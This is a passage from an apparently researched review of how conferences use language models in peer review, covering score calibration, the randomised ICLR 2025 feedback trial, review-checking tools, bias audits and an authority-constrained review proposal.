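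Kim and colleagues conclude that conferences may do better with clear examples, incentives and open disclosure than with strict rules they can't enforce. They suggest a form on which reviewers could say, for instance, that they used a model to help verify a particular theorem. Respondents also proposed that conferences provide a private LLM and log its use, as NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment* does for consenting reviewers. The logs would record what reviewers asked and copied, but not what they asked other chatbots.

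## Human calibration and the division of labour

Rules about who may use a language model don't settle how much its output should count. Many proposals leave that to people and call it human calibration. The term can mean using human scores to correct a model's scores, or teaching reviewers and chairs when to trust or overrule the model. These need different evidence, because even a well-corrected score does harm if a chair treats it as the final decision.

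### What correcting a score can fix

In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, the GPT-5.1 reviewer gave 60 ICLR papers an average score of 7.3 and the Claude reviewer 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Subtracting 3 from every GPT-5.1 score would give exactly the human average. The table shows the effect on four papers, using invented scores with the same averages.

| Paper | Human score | AI score | AI score minus 3 | AI score shifted and stretched |
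|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| B | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| D | 2.7 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Average | 4.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The AI scores are compressed, with only 0.4 points between the best and worst paper. Subtracting 3 removes the leniency but leaves the compression. The last column also matches the spread of the human scores:

new score = human average + (human spread / AI spread) × (AI score − AI average)

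Here the spread is the standard deviation, and the ratio is about 8. The new scores look much more like human ones, but they still rank paper C above paper B, while people ranked B above C. A conference with room for two papers would accept A and C whichever AI column it used.

A strictly increasing correction to a model's scores always gives a higher new score to a paper with a higher old score. It therefore can't reverse the order of two papers, however complex it is. It also can't separate two papers that the model scored equally, because its only input is the score.

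Stretching also enlarges the model's mistakes. The model scored C only 0.2 points above B, but the correction widens the gap to 1.6. In a real case from Fichtl and colleagues, human scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 and those of Llama 4 Scout 0.8. Stretching Llama's scores by a factor of about 2.4 would match the human spread, but their correlation with the human scores was −0.01, so the stretch would only amplify noise.

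*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) measured this trade-off. Shifting the models' scores by a constant removed their offset, but matching the spread of human marks required stretching the scores by factors of 1.4 to 2.1. For Claude, stretching raised a measure of agreement on grades from 0.393 to 0.491, but it also raised the average error from 7.39 to 7.58.

### Choosing the correction

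A score correction that works for one model can be wrong for another, or for the same model at a different conference. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.50 points above human reviewers at ICLR 2023, 1.81 above at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 above at NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4 scored papers about half a point below the human reviewers at both ICLR conferences, so lowering its scores would have moved them further from the human ones. Scores can also change with the input. Qwen2.5-VL's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points when Alharbi gave it the figures as well as the text.

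A venue therefore has to fix the model, its instructions and the input format before it measures the correction. It would normally measure the correction on past papers with known human scores, but the model's training data may include those papers and their reviews.

A venue can instruct the model to be stricter instead of correcting its scores afterwards. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* is the largest test of this, with ten sets of instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. The table shows five of the ten sets.

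| Instructions | Average gap from human scores | Average error per paper | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review form only | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Standard review | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Critical reviewer | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Reviewer and chair guidance, including to choose the lower score when undecided | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| The same, plus past scores and an order to lower the first score | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

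The chair's guidance removed most of the leniency and brought individual papers' scores closer to the human ones, but it hardly improved the ranking. The instructions that came closest to the human average ranked papers worst. A conference choosing papers should therefore pick instructions by how well they rank, and correct the average afterwards. The 0.423 is probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best instructions using the same papers on which they report results.

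### Corrections that add information

Changing how papers rank requires more information than a single score contains. Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, describe a reviewing tool that scores seven qualities, including originality, soundness and clarity. They used 150 ICLR 2025 submissions to find the weights that best predicted the human score from these seven scores, then tested the weights on 147 others. The choice of weights can change the ranking, for example by moving a paper with strong experiments and little originality up or down.

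The tool's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with a single human reviewer's, about the same as between two human reviewers (0.41). With 147 papers, the tool's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.55. A single human score predicted acceptance better than the tool's score did (an AUC of 0.84 against 0.75), but the human scores had influenced the acceptance decisions.

Another approach, described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), combines human judgements into one ranking, then makes the smallest changes to the model's scores that remove any contradiction with it. In the four-paper example, people ranked B above C but the model scored them 7.2 and 7.4, so the method gives both 7.3. The correction is sound, but people still have to rank the papers, which is much of the work the model was meant to save.

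Authors can supply part of this ranking without adding to reviewers' work. Under the Isotonic Mechanism, authors with several submissions rank their own papers, and software adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit that ranking. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reports that this reduced the error in scores in an experiment at ICML 2023, and that ICML adopted it in 2026. The method can't help compare papers by different authors.

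### When the human standard is biased

Calibration treats human scores as correct, so it can pass on any bias that most reviewers share. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) make this objection to AI reviewing in general in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, arguing that models learn from past reviews whose judgements of significance or novelty nobody has verified.

How much human bias carries over into the model's scores depends on the correction. Subtracting one number from every score copies only the human reviewers' overall strictness. Separate corrections for each field also copy any unfair gap between fields, and a regression like Jiang and Ng's can copy the reviewers' preference for any quality it weighs.

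A venue might still want separate corrections for different fields. In the study of 7,083 ICLR papers, the researchers adjusted each of four models' scores to match the human average and spread. All four models still scored papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points below the human reviewers, and papers on the societal and ethical side of AI above them. But human reviewers also agreed with each other less on those ethics papers than in most fields, so it isn't clear whose scores need correcting.

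The same uncertainty applies to individual features of a paper. Relative to human reviewers, all four models favoured papers with long titles. The gap between the third of papers with the longest titles and the third with the shortest was 0.74 to 0.91 points after adjusting for other differences between the papers. This looks like a fault in the models, since no venue would tell its reviewers to prefer long titles, but the comparison can't rule out that human reviewers undervalue such papers. Relative to human reviewers, the models also scored papers with many authors at top institutions 0.07 to 0.09 points lower than papers with few such authors, and the gap was significant for three of the four models. If human reviewers recognise and favour famous groups, a correction that closed this gap would make the models favour them too.

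### Helping people judge the tool

A chair can't tell from a model's score alone how much weight to give it. One remedy is to convert the score into a probability based on past papers. *Style over Substance?* did this for 504 ICLR 2026 papers with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a model's score to the chance of acceptance. All three models predicted decisions better than a constant guess, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one only 71% of the time. A chair who saw that a score of 7 meant, say, a 40% chance of acceptance would know not to rely on it. However, the curve predicts the conference's decision, not whether that decision was right.

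Reporting how close a model's scores are to human ones could mislead the same chair. In that test, Claude's scores were closer to the average of the human reviewers than a single human's scores were (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 means identical). A reviewer who gave every paper the average score could do well on this measure without helping the chair choose between papers.

It is not known whether such information changes what chairs do. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* recommends testing whether showing people a model's score improves their decisions, and how they react when they disagree with it. Until someone runs these tests, the order in which people and models work is probably better protection than a warning label.

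### The ICLR 2025 trial of feedback after the review

If the reviewer writes first and the model comments afterwards, the reviewer forms an opinion before the model can influence it. ICLR tried this order in 2025, and *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* reports the results. The organisers randomly divided the submissions into three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

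An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system checked it for three problems: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 separately drafted suggestions. A third merged them, a fourth removed wrong or trivial ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. The result had to pass four automated tests. The system was not given the reviewer's scores and was not designed to suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could read the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

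The system posted feedback on 18,946 reviews, usually three or four comments each. It found nothing to improve in 2,692 others, and for 829 its suggestions failed the tests. Each review took about a minute to process and cost about 50 cents.

| Outcome | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 26.6% of those that received feedback | 9.4% |
| Average growth of the review | 21 words | 7 words |
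| Length of authors' rebuttal | 855 words | 807 words |
| Length of reviewers' replies | 116 words | 110 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% (not a significant difference) |

In the trial's randomised comparison, feedback lengthened reviews by an average of 14 words. The best-known results, that 27% of recipients revised their reviews and that those who did added about 80 words, do not isolate the effect of the feedback. Since 9.4% of the control group also revised, perhaps a third of the recipients' revisions would have happened anyway. The 80 words come from comparing the revised reviews of people who chose to revise with their own first drafts.

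Reviewers who revised their reviews used about two-thirds of the suggestions they received, according to a language model's count. Most suggestions asked the reviewer to be more specific. Few pointed out something the reviewer had missed in the paper, because the system had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. In one such case, a reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama. The feedback pointed to the paper's results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

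Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 cases. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the conference's own summary by Zou and Thakkar, reports this as an improvement in 89% of cases. But the organisers chose the 100 from reviews whose writers had received three or four suggestions and used more than 60% of them. The result is good evidence that following the advice improves a review, but we can learn little from it about the three-quarters of recipients who left their reviews unchanged.

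The trial is the strongest evidence for any division of labour discussed here, because it was large, randomised and part of a real conference. It shows that a model can make reviews a little clearer without noticeably changing which papers are accepted. The trial does not show that reviewers saved time, because the organisers did not record hours and reviewers had more to read after finishing a review.

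### What reviewers thought of the feedback

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the reviewers who received this feedback and interviewed nine. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' ratings were slightly above neutral for the feedback's relevance (4.51) and their willingness to use it again (4.49). Their ratings of how useful and constructive it was did not differ significantly from neutral.

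Of these survey respondents, 78.4% had considered revising their reviews, but only 56.9% did. That revision rate is about twice the rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted more engaged reviewers. One who revised reported making "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Those who didn't revise mostly found the suggestions redundant or thought they concerned only wording, and one suggested laziness as a reason. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because their reviews needed it less.

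Respondents did not report feeling less accountable for their reviews because of the feedback (3.63, where 4 is neutral). This fits the procedure, in which they made every judgement before the model received it. But 51 volunteers are too few to rule out a modest effect, and a reviewer can feel accountable for a review without being able to defend it.

### Narrower jobs for the model

ACL Rolling Review gives the model an even smaller role. In *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), the organisers describe a tool that reviewers can use before submitting a review. The reviewer pastes in the weaknesses section of a draft, and REVAS checks whether each criticism is specific, verifiable and useful. Since May 2026 it has also checked for lazy objections, such as the complaint that a method is too simple. It suggests no scores, and the paper's authors can see whether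 the reviewer disclosed using it.

REVAS receives only the review, so it can't leak the paper, but it also can't detect when the reviewer has misread it. MBZUAI, the university in Abu Dhabi that hosts the tool, is testing a version that checks a review against the paper. In the first round, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the revised reviews scored better. Because REVAS did the scoring, the higher scores show that reviewers followed its advice but don't show that authors got better reviews. The organisers plan to check whether authors complain less.

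A venue can also have software check only the facts in a paper, such as its references, statistics and code. Some of these checks don't need a language model. For example, if ten people each answer a question with a whole number, their average can't be 3.48, and a program called GRIM finds such errors. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites a study in which GRIM found inconsistent averages in about half of the psychology articles tested.

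The argument for such checks is that human reviewers miss many errors. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. Models miss errors too, and a reviewer still has to confirm the ones they report. In the study of *Nature*-family papers by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 81.8% of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, and the rest were wrong. Authors may also learn to satisfy the check without fixing the problem. Baumann and colleagues report that the assistant NeurIPS tested in 2024 to check whether authors met its requirements was helpful but could be gamed.

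The model does the most work when it writes a full review without a score, as at AAAI. Leaving out the score keeps lenient or narrowly clustered model scores out of the average, but the text can still influence readers, as some of Biswas and colleagues' respondents reported.

Of these procedures, having the reviewer write first protects judgement best, and fact-checking seems most likely to catch what people miss. The two can be combined by having the model check facts after the reviewer has submitted an opinion. Some automation bias would remain, because reviewers who expect a check may read less carefully. The combination doesn't make reviewing much faster either. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers word their judgements but did not save time overall, because they had to verify what it wrote.

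### Audits, blinding and varied models

Counterfactual audits before use address bias against particular authors and take no reviewer time. Testing 250 papers under 16 affiliations requires 4,000 machine reviews, which would cost less than $4,000 at AAAI's price of under $1 each. Audits have repeatedly detected small preferences for famous universities, which is good evidence that they find this kind of bias. There seems to be no study yet of a venue that audited its model, corrected it and then measured the effect on its decisions.

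An audit can cover titles as well as names. A venue could give the same papers longer titles, which would show whether the longer titles themselves raise the models' scores. The venue should also report how much scores vary from paper to paper, since Popov found label effects that nearly vanished in the average. Like a score correction, an audit's results apply only to the model and version that the venue runs, and an audit can't test for topic bias.

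Blinding also addresses bias based on who wrote a paper, by removing identifying details, and it takes no reviewing time when the venue runs the model. Trials of double-blind review with human reviewers and audits of models both support it, although a model may still recognise some authors from the text. Venues should audit models as well as blind submissions, because an audit shows how a model treats names, while blinding also protects against bias from details nobody thought to test.

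AI reviewers from different companies can still repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do, although using varied models is supposed to reduce shared errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared human reviewers with three AI reviewers, each from a different company, and measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. Two humans did so 3.4% of the time, an AI and a human 5.1%, and two AIs 20.9%. Together, the three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of the paper that human reviewers had commented on, but only 46.3% of their specific criticisms.

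These figures support adding one AI review to a human panel much more strongly than adding three. Each extra review takes time to read, and the second and third repeat more of what the chair already has. The figures also suggest that replacing one human reviewer with an AI would leave the panel nearly as varied. With four reviews per paper, that would save a quarter of the reviewing hours, not counting time spent checking the AI's claims, but it would leave one fewer person who could answer for a judgement.

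### Tools that the venue supplies and logs

When the venue supplies the language model tool, it knows which model reviewers used, so it can audit that model, correct its scores and protect the manuscripts. Logs of reviewers' requests would also help a chair find out whether a criticism came from the reviewer or the model. Supplying the tool addresses undisclosed use and weak accountability, provided that reviewers don't use other tools instead. They would have less reason to hide their use if they had a convenient, permitted tool than they do under a ban.

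REVAS shows that a research group can host such a tool for a large reviewing service, and NeurIPS is testing a logged assistant. Neither provides evidence yet that logging makes reviews better or more honest. Logging takes reviewers little time, but organisers could need many hours to read the logs, so they would probably open them only after a complaint.

Venues can test a tool without forcing it on anyone. At ICML, Kim and colleagues randomised only reviewers who were willing to work under either rule. A conference could do the same with a logged assistant and also record reviewing time.

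### Authority-constrained review

Wang, Spinde and colleagues propose a larger change, which they call authority-constrained review. In their view, nobody can verify judgements of novelty or importance when the decision is due, so better reviewers and better models won't remove the uncertainty. They would therefore limit how much an unchecked judgement can influence the decision. A review with a score of 3 now counts as soon as the reviewer submits it, and any correction comes later. Under their proposal, the review would have to pass an independent check before it counted.

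They set out four principles. The person who writes a criticism should not be the only one to decide how much it counts. Someone else should check whether a judgement that could affect the outcome is clear, supported and correctly interpreted. Anyone affected should be able to challenge the judgement and have it revised or removed. If an unsupported judgement has influenced a decision, the record should show both the judgement and its correction.

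The version they tried splits the work into two tracks that run without sharing intermediate results. In the first, a model writes a critique without a score, and people say where they agree or disagree and give their own ratings. In the second, people write critiques, and a model infers the rating each critique implies and checks whether its claims are sound. The chair receives everything from both tracks and makes the decision.

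The proposal addresses careless, false or generated criticism without requiring anyone to work out who wrote it. A reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's claim that an experiment is missing would face the same check as one who had misread the paper.

Wang and colleagues compare the work involved, using F for the time a full review takes and S for the time it takes to check one. The hours below are illustrative, with F set at five hours and S at two.

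| Arrangement for one paper | Reviewers' time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary human reviews | 4F | 20 hours |
| Four human reviews, each checked by another person | 4F + 4S | 28 hours |
| Two human reviews checked by a model, and one AI critique judged by two people | 2F + 2S | 14 hours |

The mixed arrangement replaces two of the four full human reviews with two people judging an AI critique. It saves time whenever judging the critique is quicker than reviewing the paper, but the comparison is fair only if those two people are an adequate substitute for two reviewers.

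The only test so far used one paper, which ICLR rejected in 2025 after reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four recruited researchers judged a critique of it by ChatGPT 5.1, and all found this easier than ordinary reviewing. But two of them never opened the paper. They saved some of their time by skipping reading that a reviewer should do, and neither could have defended a judgement against the authors' objections.

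The four gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have drawn them towards the middle of the scale. If so, a critique without a score can still influence its readers, and the two human ratings based on it are less independent than two separate reviews. Chance could also explain the scores, since there was only one paper and the people were different.

On the other track, the model read the four original critiques without their scores and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. It flagged the review behind the score of 3 as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. The model may have exposed a harsh score that the text didn't support, as intended, or it may have been too lenient. When ChatGPT rated the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8 and found no problems, while people who read the same critique gave it a 5 or a 6. A lenient model checking reviews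 would weaken negative ones more often than positive ones, which would bring back the bias that the arrangement is meant to contain.

A venue could test for this before using such a checker by planting equally weak criticism and equally weak praise in old reviews and comparing how often the model flags each. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with AI checks of existing human reviews, without replacing any reviewer or chair, and checking clear accept or reject judgements first when resources are short. The ICLR trial showed that a conference can run such checks on thousands of reviews at about 50 cents each. The trial did not use the model to weight reviews, and that part of the proposal still lacks evidence.
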